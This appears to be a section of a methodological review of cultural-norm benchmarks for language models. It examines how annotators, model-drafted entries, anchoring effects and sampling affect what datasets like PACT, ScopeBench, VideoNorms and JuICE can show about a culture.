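*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) looks at regions within a smaller country, using 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. The results show that models know some regions better than others. Because the questions range from language to the economy and transport, the results do not measure how much manners vary between regions.

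### The objection from anthropology

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks (standard tests for language models), including NormAd and Social Chemistry 101. They draw on anthropology, where many researchers no longer list a people's traits and instead study culture as something that people practise, dispute and change. Three of the six problems they identify concern which people a benchmark describes: benchmarks equate nations with cultures, let a few annotators represent a whole group, and assume that members of the group agree.

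They argue that national borders result from colonisation, migration and politics, so there is little reason to expect a single way of life within a country. But two of the datasets they criticise use labels broader than a country. SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Sorting by country would improve both. Their summary table is also not fully reliable. In it, they fault NormAd for its annotators and its assumption of consensus, but not for equating nations with cultures, even though every NormAd entry is labelled with a country.

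The criticism of annotators also applies to norm datasets. Three people labelled the Iranian norms, three reviewed the Chinese-American pairs, and three students from each of three countries tried out NormAd-ETI. Even if researchers picked three people at random, a community that makes up a fifth of the country would be left out about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Real panels are not random samples, since their members usually read English and often have a degree or work online.

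A reviewer can know about groups other than their own. Someone from Chennai may know that people in Punjab do things differently, but if the form allows only one label per country, they have nowhere to record this. A majority vote then removes any remaining disagreement between reviewers. Statistical methods can sometimes find subgroups from the answers, but they need far more than three respondents.

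AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local and migrant communities, and would record disputes as data. Their review is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often a country label misleads. In the conference version, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say they don't claim that their sample is statistically representative.

### Disagreement among people from one country

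In PACT, the dataset that sets cultural norms against personal preferences, each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, such as a host, whose country determines the norm. Borah and colleagues varied whether the actor comes from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one, and whether each person is younger or older, and male or female. This gives 48 versions of each scenario (3 country relations × 16 combinations of age and gender) and 318,720 in total.

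Borah and colleagues report on their project page that the share of model answers letting the actor follow a personal preference varied by 7.8 percentage points with country and context, 1.0 with age and 0.7 with gender. Models allowed the preference least often for locals, in 12.2% of cases, compared with up to 16.7% for foreigners. The share varied much more between models, from 0.8% to 34.2%.

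These figures describe models, not people. Llama, for example, was most permissive about Australia and strictest about Bangladesh, and Borah and colleagues warn that such patterns may come from stereotypes in the training data. The small effects of age and gender also don't show that norms are much the same for everyone in a country, because the researchers changed the description of the actor but kept the norm fixed. PACT includes an Afghan norm of wearing a hijab that covers the hair before going out. The total of 318,720 is exactly 48 times the number of source scenarios, so half the versions of this scenario presumably have a male actor. A dataset that recorded whom each norm applies to would not contain those versions.

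PACT's survey of 200 people is better evidence about variation within a country. Participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged scenarios from NormAd, saying both what they would personally do and what most people would consider appropriate. Agreement, the share who chose the more popular of the two options, was 80–81% for scenarios set in the participants' own country, 89–91% for nearby countries and 88–89% for distant ones.

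Borah and colleagues conclude that people see norms in their own country as more negotiable. That may be right, but the instructions could also explain the result. Participants read that one option followed the local expectation and the other followed the actor's preference. A Briton who knows nothing about Afghan manners can only trust that description, while an Afghan can reject it. Outsiders can therefore agree with one another without knowing the local norms.

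When asked what most people in their own country would consider appropriate, participants chose the recorded norm 69.3% of the time and the option the survey had presented as a mere preference the other 30.7%. Some of the answers that departed from the norm probably reflect real variation within the country, while others may mean that the entry is wrong, but the figures don't show which.

Asking people about both themselves and others helps to separate what they want from what they think others expect. One NormAd entry for Brazil puts social connection before the order of a queue. In a group of Brazilians, at most 20% said they would follow this norm themselves, but 60–80% said most people would consider it appropriate.

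The size of the gap between insiders and outsiders is uncertain. Figures such as 20% and 80% suggest that some groups had only five members. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two options, the more popular option gets 69% of the choices on average, so measured agreement can be high in small groups even when there is no consensus. The comparison also involves different scenarios, since the one about a Brazilian queue is a home scenario only for Brazilians.

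The study provides little evidence of whether answers differ by age or gender. To test this, the researchers removed participants' age and gender from a statistical model of the answers and measured how much worse the model fitted. The difference in fit was exactly zero for both questions, which almost never happens with real data. This is probably because they left in a term combining participants' and receivers' demographics, which already contained the same information. They acknowledge that they didn't examine religion, class or caste.

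### Norms for one community and norms for everyone

The ban on torture is meant to bind everyone, whereas a rule about chopsticks binds at most the people who use them. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, use "scope" to mean the range of people a norm applies to, and they built a dataset to test whether models recognise it. Of its 3,323 norms, 975 are labelled "universal" and 2,348 are labelled "specific" and assigned to one of 49 countries.

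The universal norms come from benchmarks for AI safety and ethics (647), human-rights documents and other international law (176), medical ethics standards (100) and theories of values (52). The specific norms come from existing cultural collections and from a survey that asked residents of each country for behaviour that outsiders might not know about. Contributors stated whether they belonged to the country's mainstream group or to a subculture, but the published counts are by country only.

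Three annotators then reviewed each candidate. They saw the norm, its source and its existing label, and said whether they agreed with the label. Liang and colleagues kept a norm if at least two agreed, which removed 1,022 of 4,345 candidates. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so most annotators had rejected the existing label for each of the removed norms, which the researchers describe as ambiguous. The researchers could have switched these labels, but they discarded the norms instead, so source and label still match perfectly. Every norm from a rights document or safety benchmark is labeled universal, and every norm from the survey or a cultural collection is labeled specific.

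In this dataset, then, the label can't be separated from the source. It is also closely tied to the type of norm:

| Type of norm | Specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | 1,750 | 0 |
| Religious | 211 | 0 |
| Etiquette | 133 | 0 |
| Social norm | 132 | 689 |
| Legal | 122 | 286 |

A rule that labels every legal or social norm universal and all others specific, regardless of what the text says, would be right for 3,069 of the 3,323 norms (92.4%). The 21 models, which were given only the text, scored between 77.1% and 98.1%, and ten of them scored lower than this rule.

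A model might therefore do well by recognising style. "No one shall be subjected to torture" sounds like a treaty, and a sentence about a bowl of rice sounds like a guidebook. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues don't report testing a classifier that sees only style or source. Human annotators who saw only the text recovered 94% of the labels in a sample of 100, with substantial agreement between them, but they could have used the same clues. Researchers could check this by rewriting all the norms in the same plain style and repeating the test. They could also score models separately on the 254 specific norms that are legal or social, where the type of norm suggests the wrong label.

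Style can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms specific. Part of the reason may be that the definition of "universal" is inconsistent. The paper defines a universal norm as one that binds everyone, whatever their culture. The prompt for models instead describes a norm that "applies broadly across most human societies", and the annotators' instructions describe one that people broadly recognise and uphold. A treaty article on equality for women might bind everyone under the paper's definition while many societies fail to uphold it. A model that calls the article specific for that reason has answered a factual question correctly, but its answer is counted as an error.

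Human annotators face the same difficulty with ordinary manners. ScopeBench takes 156 of its universal norms from Social Chemistry 101, which CH-Wang and colleagues treat as a record of American views. A rule against stealing could be both American and universal, but readers can't tell from the source which rules are both.

Two labels also can't represent norms that several countries share. Liang and colleagues illustrate specific norms with the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, because this recalls a funeral rite. Many people in Japan avoid it for much the same reason. In one test, a model must say whether a norm is tied to the culture of each of four countries, and a yes for any country except the source counts as an error. All 21 models made more of these errors with a neighbour of the source country than with distant countries. The researchers interpret this as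 imprecise knowledge, but in some cases the neighbours may share the custom.

### Rewriting an entry for a stated population

The Indian entry in NormAd-ETI says that it is correct to eat with the right hand or with both hands together. A version that names its population might read: "In 2026, most adults in Tamil Nadu think that anyone who eats by hand at a family meal at home, including a foreign guest, should use the right hand. People with an injured right hand are an exception." The details are hypothetical, but each gives a researcher something to check:

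| Addition | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Most adults in Tamil Nadu | Whether more than half of a sample of adults there hold this view, and whether the share differs in Punjab |
| At a family meal at home | Whether people answer differently about a restaurant, or about a snack such as Lisa's cookie |
| Anyone who eats by hand, including a foreign guest | Whether people hold visitors to the same rule as relatives |
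| Except people with an injured right hand | Whether disapproval of the left hand falls when the eater has an injury |
| In 2026 | Whether a later survey finds a change |

The survey might contradict any of these details and confirm the rest. If people in Tamil Nadu excuse foreign guests, for example, an editor can correct that clause and keep the others. An editor can't correct the original entry this way, because a critic who cites a tolerant host and a defender who cites a strict one could both be describing India.

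Entries of this kind are expensive. India alone has 28 states and 8 union territories, and a separate survey for each state, setting and type of guest is impractical for a dataset that covers 75 countries. Adding details without evidence would make the entries worse, since a language model can write "in Tamil Nadu" as easily as "in India" and the narrower claim looks better researched. When researchers don't know how widely a norm applies, they can at least say whom they consulted, as in "three graduate students from India said that guests should eat with the right hand". This wording claims less about India but lets readers see the evidence for the claim.

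## What editing by cultural experts can establish

Knowing who approved an entry helps readers only if they also know what those people were able to judge, because norm datasets use "expert" for people with very different backgrounds.

### Who counts as an expert

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, designed a test of conversational style with four professors of psychology, behavioural science and communication, each of whom had studied culture for over a decade. Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, also used "cultural experts" to sort Chinese norms into themes, but these were graduate students from that culture. The Cultural Atlas relies on interviews with community members. Other projects require only that reviewers have lived in the country for a minimum period, such as ten years or half their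 lives.

Cultural experts know different things. A professor who has compared apologies in a dozen countries may spot a Japanese custom in a list of Chinese ones, but may never have worked in a Chinese office. A young clerk in Shanghai knows how colleagues apologise now, but not whether farmers in Gansu do the same. The compilers of a reference work have heard from more people than either, but they depend on what those people chose to tell them.

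People can also know a custom without being able to describe it, much as most people speak their first language correctly without being able to explain its grammar. In *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers to write 20 short dialogues in English and 20 in Chinese, and had raters compare them with ChatGPT's. The human-written English dialogues scored higher than ChatGPT's for sounding native (4.95 against 4.78 out of 5) but lower for coherence (4.20 against 4.85). The human-written Chinese dialogues scored higher on every measure. Many projects have a model write the text and a person correct it, because people can struggle to describe customs they know, and models can write fluently about customs they get wrong.

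### Three editors and one draft

In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed this division of labour with unusual care. They cut 15-second clips from four American television shows, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four Chinese ones. For each clip, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted a norm, named the person it applied to, labelled the person's behaviour as adherence or violation, and cited words and gestures as evidence. This produced 511 American drafts and 500 Chinese ones.

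Three annotators from each country then separately checked every field of every draft. All six were in their twenties, had a bachelor's degree, had lived in their country all their lives and described themselves as monocultural. Each first practised on 20 drafts and received feedback.

The American annotators changed between 18% and 26% of fields, depending on the show, and the Chinese annotators between 42% and 53%. Varimalla and colleagues take the difference as a warning against fully automatic norm extraction, especially for cultures that are scarce in training data. The rates also vary by field:

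| Field | Changed in US drafts | Changed in Chinese drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 5.0% | 56.8% |
| Category, such as greeting or apology | 14.6% | 50.8% |
| Person the norm applies to | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| The norm itself | 17.0% | 57.9% |
| Adherence or violation | 13.6% | 26.3% |
| Words cited as evidence | 23.4% | 64.5% |
| Gestures and other nonverbal evidence | 19.7% | 53.9% |

An edit rate measures how often an editor's version differs from the draft. It is a good measure of how much work the drafts left for editors, but a poor measure of how many drafts were false, because polishing an awkward Mandarin sentence counts as much as replacing an invented custom. With three editors per country, one demanding editor can also raise the rate considerably.

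Most of these fields describe the clip. Anyone who understands Mandarin can check whether a character said the quoted words, and correcting the quotation makes the entry more faithful to a sitcom. The row for the norm itself comes closest to a claim about China. The average edit rate also depends on which fields are counted. The US rates for all nine fields, including the start and end times that editors rarely changed, average about 14%. This is lower than the published figure for any US show, so the published figures presumably leave some fields out.

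An edit rate also doesn't show how many errors remain or whether the edits were improvements. If editors change 17% of American norms, the other 83% may all be correct or may include mistakes the editors missed. The same uncertainty applies to the 42% left unchanged when the edit rate is 58%.

Comparing three editors' work gives some idea of how much the result depends on who does the editing. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American items but only 14.2% of the Chinese ones. All three disagreed on 8.2% of American items and 40.8% of Chinese items. Chance-corrected agreement on the label alone was much higher, but that calculation covers only items where the editors already agreed on the norm. If Varimalla and colleagues had hired a single Chinese editor, all 500 entries would have looked finished, even though two other equally qualified people would each have produced something different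 for about 200 of them.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many unanimous items appear to be drafts that nobody changed, where the editors agreed only in accepting Gemini's wording. The American editors left the wording of a norm unchanged 83% of the time and the Chinese editors 42% of the time. If they had decided independently, all three would have left the same norm unchanged in 57% of American cases (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83) and 7% of Chinese ones, which is fairly close to the reported agreement. The calculation is rough, because editors tend to object to the same bad drafts and agreement may have depended on other fields too.

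When only two of the three editors agreed, two more annotators voted, and the item entered the final benchmark if four of the five agreed. The editors were initially unanimous on at most 71 of the 269 items in the Chinese half of the benchmark, so at least 198 (74%) needed the extra vote. This is a reasonable way to select clear cases for testing models, but it leaves out the scenes on which Chinese viewers differ most.

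### How a draft influences its editor

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may contain this bias, and cite the independent editing and high edit rates as protection. The Chinese editors clearly did not accept the drafts uncritically, but an editor can rewrite half of a draft and still accept its basic idea. For example, an editor might keep the idea that a scene is about apologising when a Chinese viewer starting afresh would have said it was about respect for an older colleague.

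To measure anchoring, researchers need a comparison group that never sees the draft. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers used 20 themes to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt. Majority votes among unaided workers included only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% among workers who saw the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

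The suggestions also made people agree more. All five workers chose GPT-4's label in 8% of cases when unaided, compared with 38% when the interface had already highlighted that label. Someone who saw only the aided results could mistake this agreement for evidence of a clear task and careful workers. The suggestions changed what workers found, too. Unaided majorities found four excerpts in which people said they based decisions on data, while majorities who had read GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

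Because these labels have no answer key, the experiment can't show whether the suggestions misled people or reminded them of something they had missed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. In it, 2,784 crowd workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could notice only by understanding the rules for which figures count.

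A false norm is more like the last kind of error than like a misspelled number, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the editor has to compare the sentence with what they know. Most workers also rejected a figure that was correct. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Editors can likewise make an entry worse by changing it.

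Beck and colleagues also varied how much work an objection took. Workers who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, but their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The television project sensibly required editors to confirm the norms they agreed with, but objecting still took more work, because an editor who objected had to write a better norm.

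Survey researchers have long called this problem dependent verification, in which one person checks a code that another has already assigned. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work finding that errors left after such checks are more systematic than the errors of people working alone. A majority vote among three people usually removes unrelated slips, but it confirms a plausible falsehood in a shared draft if all three miss it.

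None of these participants was a cultural expert. Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists, or people with a personal connection to a community, might resist suggestions better than crowd workers did. A Chinese editor can draw on their own knowledge to reject a bad claim about Chinese greetings, but may know too little to judge a claim about weddings in a distant province and could be persuaded by a fluent draft. Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so an editor's attitude to AI probably matters as well as their knowledge.

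### Errors and norms that editors miss

An editor who works through a list of norms judges the ones on it. Varimalla and colleagues say they aimed for correct norms and did not try to cover all the norms that might apply. Correctness is enough for a test question about one scene. But if people will treat a dataset as a description of a culture, the omissions matter, and correcting the listed norms would not reveal them.

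Li and colleagues' dataset, NormDial, shows how omissions arise even when the starting material is good. They began with guidelines from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that produces language data. The guidelines gave five Chinese norms for each of ten kinds of conversation, such as apologies, requests and condolences. ChatGPT proposed more norms in the same style. People with at least ten years' experience of the culture then corrected the proposals and removed those that were false, vague, misplaced or not specific to China. At most 50 of the final 133 Chinese norms came from the guidelines.

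For the American list, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Chinese norms one by one and asked whether Americans had an equivalent or did something different. American reviewers corrected the results, which gave 134 norms. All of them could be accurate and the list would still cover only topics from the Chinese list. If Americans have a rule about small talk with strangers that corresponds to nothing on the Chinese list, this procedure would not produce it, and reviewers would have no related entry to correct.

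People also overlook things in the texts they read. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had annotators read short texts in several languages and mark what each revealed about its writer, such as being vegetarian. The researchers then re-examined cases where people and models disagreed. For eight of nine labels, more than 90% of the marks people had made were right, but for most labels they had found only about half of the cases. Because the sample consisted of disputed texts, the true share of omissions is probably smaller. Still, checking only the marks people made would have missed these omissions and suggested that their work was excellent.

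Researchers can estimate how many errors editors miss by having two of them check the same entries independently. Suppose one editor finds 20 errors in a set of norm entries, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first editor found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds, so the 20 they found are probably about two-thirds of the total, which suggests 30 errors altogether (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The editors found 25 between them, which leaves about five that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from two catches.

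This method assumes that the two searches are unrelated and that all errors are about equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that nearly everyone misses them, or if both editors read the same persuasive draft and accept the same mistakes.

*JuICE* (2026) collected 1,050 answers that language models had written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, including stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Two native speakers and two language models separately marked cultural and linguistic errors in each answer. Each speaker then judged the errors that the other speaker and the models had marked. An error entered the dataset only if every human judge accepted it.

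On the first pass, people marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer. The final dataset contains 7,470 errors, or 7.1 per answer. It is unclear whether the 2.26 is the average for each reader or for both combined. If it is for each reader, the two readers marked at most 4.5 errors per answer and so missed at least 36% of the errors that people later accepted. If it is for both combined, they missed at least 68%. The true shares could be higher, since there may be errors that neither people nor models found.

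In the second stage, judges accepted 84–93% of the errors that models had marked, depending on the country, language and model, but only 64–87% of those that another person had marked. The higher rate may be justified, because models mostly flagged mistakes in grammar or fact, which are easier to confirm. But the judges saw an explanation when deciding, and it may have influenced some of them. The count of missed errors could therefore include a few that were not errors.

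People were better than models at noticing subtler errors of interpretation. For example, one story set in Indonesia presented the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death. Such errors made up 46.5% of those marked by people, compared with 24.0% of those marked by GPT-5.1 and 39.1% of those marked by Gemini 3 Pro. In later tests of a wider range of models, none found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. A second model can help an editor catch more mistakes, but it cannot replace a second person.

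The readers in *JuICE* were not typical of their countries either. In South Korea, nine of the ten were women and eight were under 25. In Bangladesh, 13 of the 14 were men. An older Korean man might have noticed other errors and rejected some that the group accepted.

### Faithful to what?

Editors approve an entry when they judge that it matches a source, and the source differs between projects. The editors of television scenes compared most fields with a clip. The reviewers of NormAd-ETI compared rules with the Cultural Atlas. Li and colleagues told reviewers to judge whether norms were correct from their own lived experience. A match is evidence about a population only to the extent that the source represents that population.

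*JuICE* tried to find errors automatically by extracting cultural claims from the models' answers and searching the web for support. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim where native speakers had marked an error. One answer correctly defined *han*, a Korean idea of collective sorrow, but Korean readers considered the passage wrong because it used the term in an account of funerals as if it were about mourning the dead. Checking the definition against an encyclopedia might not have revealed this error.

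In that case, people who knew the culture did better than a source, which is the best reason to employ them. But their experience may differ from that of the country as a whole, and the edit rate doesn't distinguish a change that brings an entry closer to one editor's experience from a change that makes it more accurate.

Li and colleagues write that a "ground truth" set of norms is impossible for any culture, because norms are aggregate judgments that change over time. This is a fair objection to a permanent answer key, but a survey can still estimate the aggregate judgments of people in a country in a given year. If norms change, an editor's approval also needs to be dated.

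### Checking only a sample

Varimalla and colleagues had people read every draft. For many larger datasets, people read only a few hundred entries, and the makers assume the rest are similar. Havaldar and colleagues criticise this practice, citing CultureBank among others, and kept their own dataset small enough to read in full. They read all 240 replies, five for each of 48 conversations, and made minor edits to about 30.

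People can estimate a dataset's overall error rate by reading a small share of its entries, as long as the sample is random. If 10% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 200 will usually give an estimate between 6% and 14%, whether the dataset has 5,000 entries or five million.

Pujari and Goldwasser had a model generate about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations for Chinese conversations. Native annotators judged 726 of them and found 19% irrelevant to the conversation. Filtering by other models reduced this to 11.6%. If the same rate holds for the whole collection, roughly 10,000 irrelevant descriptions remain, and nobody knows which ones they are. These errors may be tolerable in training data, where a model can learn from the general pattern, and the descriptions did improve the performance of Pujari and Goldwasser's models. They are a bigger problem in a test, where each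 wrong item causes a right answer to be marked wrong.

An overall rate can also hide poor results for one culture. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT expand their norms into 4,231 situations and checked whether 218 of them matched their norms. All 56 of the Chinese violations did, but only 40 of the 54 American ones (74%) did. With so few cases, the true American figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 85%. Finding such differences in a dataset with 75 countries requires far larger samples. Crowd workers checked 300 entries of NormAd-ETI, an average of four per country, so they could not have noticed if the entries for Sudan were much worse than those for Canada.

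Checking every item in a dataset doesn't guarantee its validity either, if the checkers can judge only some of its qualities. Havaldar and colleagues checked that their 240 replies sounded natural and ranged, for example, from boastful to humble. Three annotators from each of eight countries then judged which replies suit a conversation in their own culture, such as Nigerian or Japanese. The evidence about each culture therefore comes from three people, even though the researchers checked every reply.

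### Editing is cheaper than writing

Dataset builders can answer much of this criticism by pointing to the difficulty of having people write the material from scratch. In a pilot study, Varimalla and colleagues asked annotators to write norms for clips this way. So many norms could apply to each clip that the annotators disagreed widely, and the work was slow, tiring and expensive. Li and colleagues report that an average annotator needed over an hour to write 20 dialogues. Pujari and Goldwasser say that collecting norms from people at the scale of their dataset would have been impractical or hugely expensive. An edited draft with some remaining errors may well be better than no dataset, or than one so small that it covers only a few situations.

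This is a strong argument for drafting text by machine, but a weaker one for labelling by machine, because people can choose labels quickly. In the experiment on vaccination, unaided workers spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79 seconds. They also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference, but there was no sign that the labels saved time. The Iranian dataset is a sensible compromise, since Claude drafted the behaviours and people chose the labels.

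The cost argument also concerns the whole dataset, but testing the editing requires only a small part of it. *WhoSaidIt* describes an inexpensive safeguard in which annotators give their own judgment before seeing the model's answer. A norms project with 1,000 edited entries could ask a second expert to write norms for 50 of the same situations without seeing the drafts. Comparing the two versions would show what the first editor had accepted from the model and which norms the model had never suggested. Where the versions differed, someone would still have to decide whether one was wrong or both norms applied, because a single dinner can involve rules about food, age and thanks.

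## What concrete examples add to a norm statement

Two editors can approve the same norm statement while picturing different behaviour. To reduce this risk, many dataset makers attach a concrete example to each norm, such as a story (NormAd-ETI) or a video clip (Varimalla and colleagues).

### How an example fixes the meaning of a norm

The Egyptian rule about leaving a little food on the plate doesn't specify who should do so or at which meals. The story about Michael supplies both details, since he is a guest at a friend's dinner party, and its label marks an empty plate as a violation. A reviewer who thinks the custom applies only at formal banquets might approve the rule alone, but can object to the story.

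A change of setting can reverse a judgment. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) reports five people's judgments of each of about 2,000 combinations of an action and a picture. Reading a book is usually harmless, but it is wrong if the picture shows the reader driving.

"Respect elders" is much vaguer than either of these. In *Age Differences in Leadership Positions Across Cultures* (2021), Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues cite work that finds 14 forms of respect for elders in Confucian teaching. One is asking older people for advice, and another is obeying them without talking back. Suppose annotators read two stories about a young woman called Lin and decide whether she follows the norm:

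- Lin carries her grandfather's shopping upstairs and asks him how to repair a leaking tap.
- Lin's grandfather tells her to turn down a job in another city. She hears him out, thanks him and takes the job.

Almost everyone would agree that Lin respects her grandfather in the shopping story. Annotators would disagree about the job story, because Lin listens but doesn't obey. Before reading the stories, they could all have approved "respect elders" without noticing that they disagreed about what it requires.

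Du and Ge (2026), in *The impact of college students' dual filial piety on filial practice*, found a similar division when they surveyed 821 students in China's Guizhou province about their attitudes to parents. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement averaged 4.72 for statements about mutual care, such as paying attention to parents' health, and 3.83 for statements about obedience, such as following parents' opinions in a disagreement. The two scores had a correlation of −0.65, so students who agreed more with one set of statements tended to agree less with the other. These volunteers from one province don't represent China, but their answers show that a single entry about respecting parents could combine two norms that many people weigh against each other.

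The choice of example can also change whether two groups seem to differ. In *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States*, Lim, Lau and Cheng (2022) asked Asian and white Americans to rate similar statements from 1 to 7. The groups hardly differed on gratitude and care (5.76 and 5.81). On obedience, the Asian Americans scored somewhat higher (3.54 against 3.10), although both averages were below the middle of the scale. The groups would therefore seem to share a norm of respect for parents if a dataset illustrated it with a story about care, but to differ modestly if the story were about obedience.

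Older people understand respect differently. Among those interviewed for *Respect in the Eyes of Non-Urban Elders*, one mentioned a soft voice, another mentioned mutual understanding, and a third said respect means not interfering with other people. A grandson who keeps urging his grandmother to see a doctor shows respect if respect means care, but not if it means leaving people alone.

Abstract wording causes another problem when researchers compare countries. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Chinese and American participants rated abstract values. The ratings barely related to the differences that experts on the two cultures had predicted, whereas answers to concrete scenarios about the same values fitted the predictions. Heine and colleagues suggest that people rate themselves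 against those around them. A man who is 5 feet 9 may feel tall where the average is 5 feet 8 and short where it is 6 feet. Similarly, people in two countries could call themselves fairly respectful yet behave very differently. A scenario avoids this by giving everyone the same act to judge. But the study used the experts' predictions as its standard, so it shows only that scenarios agree better with experts, who may be mistaken.

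### Norms that hold almost everywhere

"It is disgraceful to kill a child" is an accurate norm for Iran, but equally accurate for any other country. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked Iranians to rate this rule, among others, in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* To see which norms people and GPT-4 would draw from the same stories, they took the plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States from English Wikipedia. They recruited 88 people who had lived in these countries for at least five of the previous 15 years. Three participants from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that they thought people there would accept.

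GPT-4 wrote five rules for each plot without being told which culture to consider, and another five as someone with that country's cultural background. A separate group of 56 people then rated the rules, about five people per rule. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 on how accurate it was for their country and how specific it was to that country, and said whether it reinforced a stereotype. Liu and colleagues report 396–441 human-written rules per country. If three writers each wrote at most five rules per film for 20 films, they could have produced only 300, so these figures presumably include GPT-4's 200.

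GPT-4's rules scored at least 3.8 for accuracy in every country. They matched the human rules for India and Iran, scored 0.1 points higher for the United States, and scored 0.2 points lower for China. Both sets of rules were fairly generic, averaging between 1.7 and 2.8 for specificity, but the human rules were more specific by an estimated 0.17 points. Naming the country in the prompt made no significant difference.

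The gap in specificity is small, and the instructions may explain part of it. The human writers first answered questions about pictures of things such as their country's flag and festivals, and were told to base their rules on its culture. GPT-4 was told to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, which encourages basic rules, although it was also told not to be too generic. The people who wrote and rated rules for China, India and Iran lived in English-speaking countries, so they may have been less familiar with recent customs in their home countries.

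Even so, the study shows a weakness in accuracy checks. If Liu and colleagues had asked only about accuracy, they would have found no difference between the human and GPT-4 rules for India and Iran. A model could generate a dataset of statements such as "it is rude to curse at people" that would pass the review for every country without showing how those countries differ. Generic norms still belong in a dataset meant to describe all the rules people live by, but they become misleading when researchers present them as knowledge of a particular culture.

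Raters can agree that a norm is accurate but disagree about whether it is specific. Five Chinese raters all gave "It is important to study hard in school" the top score for accuracy, but their scores for specificity were 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. All five also considered it a stereotype, so reviewers may consider a norm both stereotypical and true. People seem to agree more when the choice is simpler. Two annotators sorted 100 norms into universal and specific for Liang and colleagues, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, though they may have been able to guess many of the answers from the style of the norms.

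Reviews are also hard to interpret when reviewers approve everything. For *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students from each country judged whether model-written norms were representative of their culture. In some countries, both accepted every norm. The norms may all have been good, or the students may have been willing to accept anything that sounded reasonable. Researchers could find out by adding false norms and generic ones, such as the rule against killing children, and checking whether reviewers distinguished these from the other norms.

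Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a way to measure specificity. They take an estimate of how common something is in one culture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the average estimate for other cultures:

specificity = commonness in the culture − average commonness elsewhere

If 55% of guests in country X take off their shoes and 5% do so elsewhere, the custom scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. If 95% do so elsewhere, it scores −0.40. A score near zero means that the custom is about as common in country X as elsewhere, though it may be rare in both.

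Ohashi and Iyatomi applied the index to a Japanese test of moral judgment and found that 3,217 of its 3,992 items (81%) scored 0.1 or less. Llama 3.1 answered 84% of these items correctly but only about 72% of the others. Its overall score of 81% therefore mostly reflects items that require little knowledge of Japan. The accuracy of a model trained specifically on Japanese fell much less, from 92% to about 90%, which suggests that the remaining items depend on such knowledge. However, a language model estimated commonness, so its mistakes about Japan and the comparison countries can distort the index.

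### Testing a norm with two pictures

A pair of examples can show where a norm stops applying. In one pair from NormViz, a picture dataset by Yerukola and colleagues, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. The plate with four is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the plate with three has no special meaning. Someone who knows only that Japanese people care about gifts could not tell which plate is offensive.

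Yerukola and colleagues began with 7,463 norms, more than three-quarters of them from NormAd. GPT-4o removed those that a picture could not show clearly, such as "remain humble". It also removed a norm about a tea set from the bride's family, because a viewer can't see which family gave it. For each remaining norm, GPT-4o described one scene that follows or breaks it and a similar scene meant to be neutral. Image generators produced most of the pictures, and the researchers found others on the web.

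The 212 annotators from 16 countries each judged between 70 and 150 of the 8,456 candidate pairs, and the plan was to have three people judge every pair. They rated how well each picture matched its description, labelled the behaviour in it as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and checked that both pictures concerned the same norm. Yerukola and colleagues kept a pair if it met all of these conditions:

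- No picture was a bad match for its description.
- A majority agreed on the label for each picture.
- The annotators confirmed that both pictures showed the same norm.
- The two pictures had different labels.

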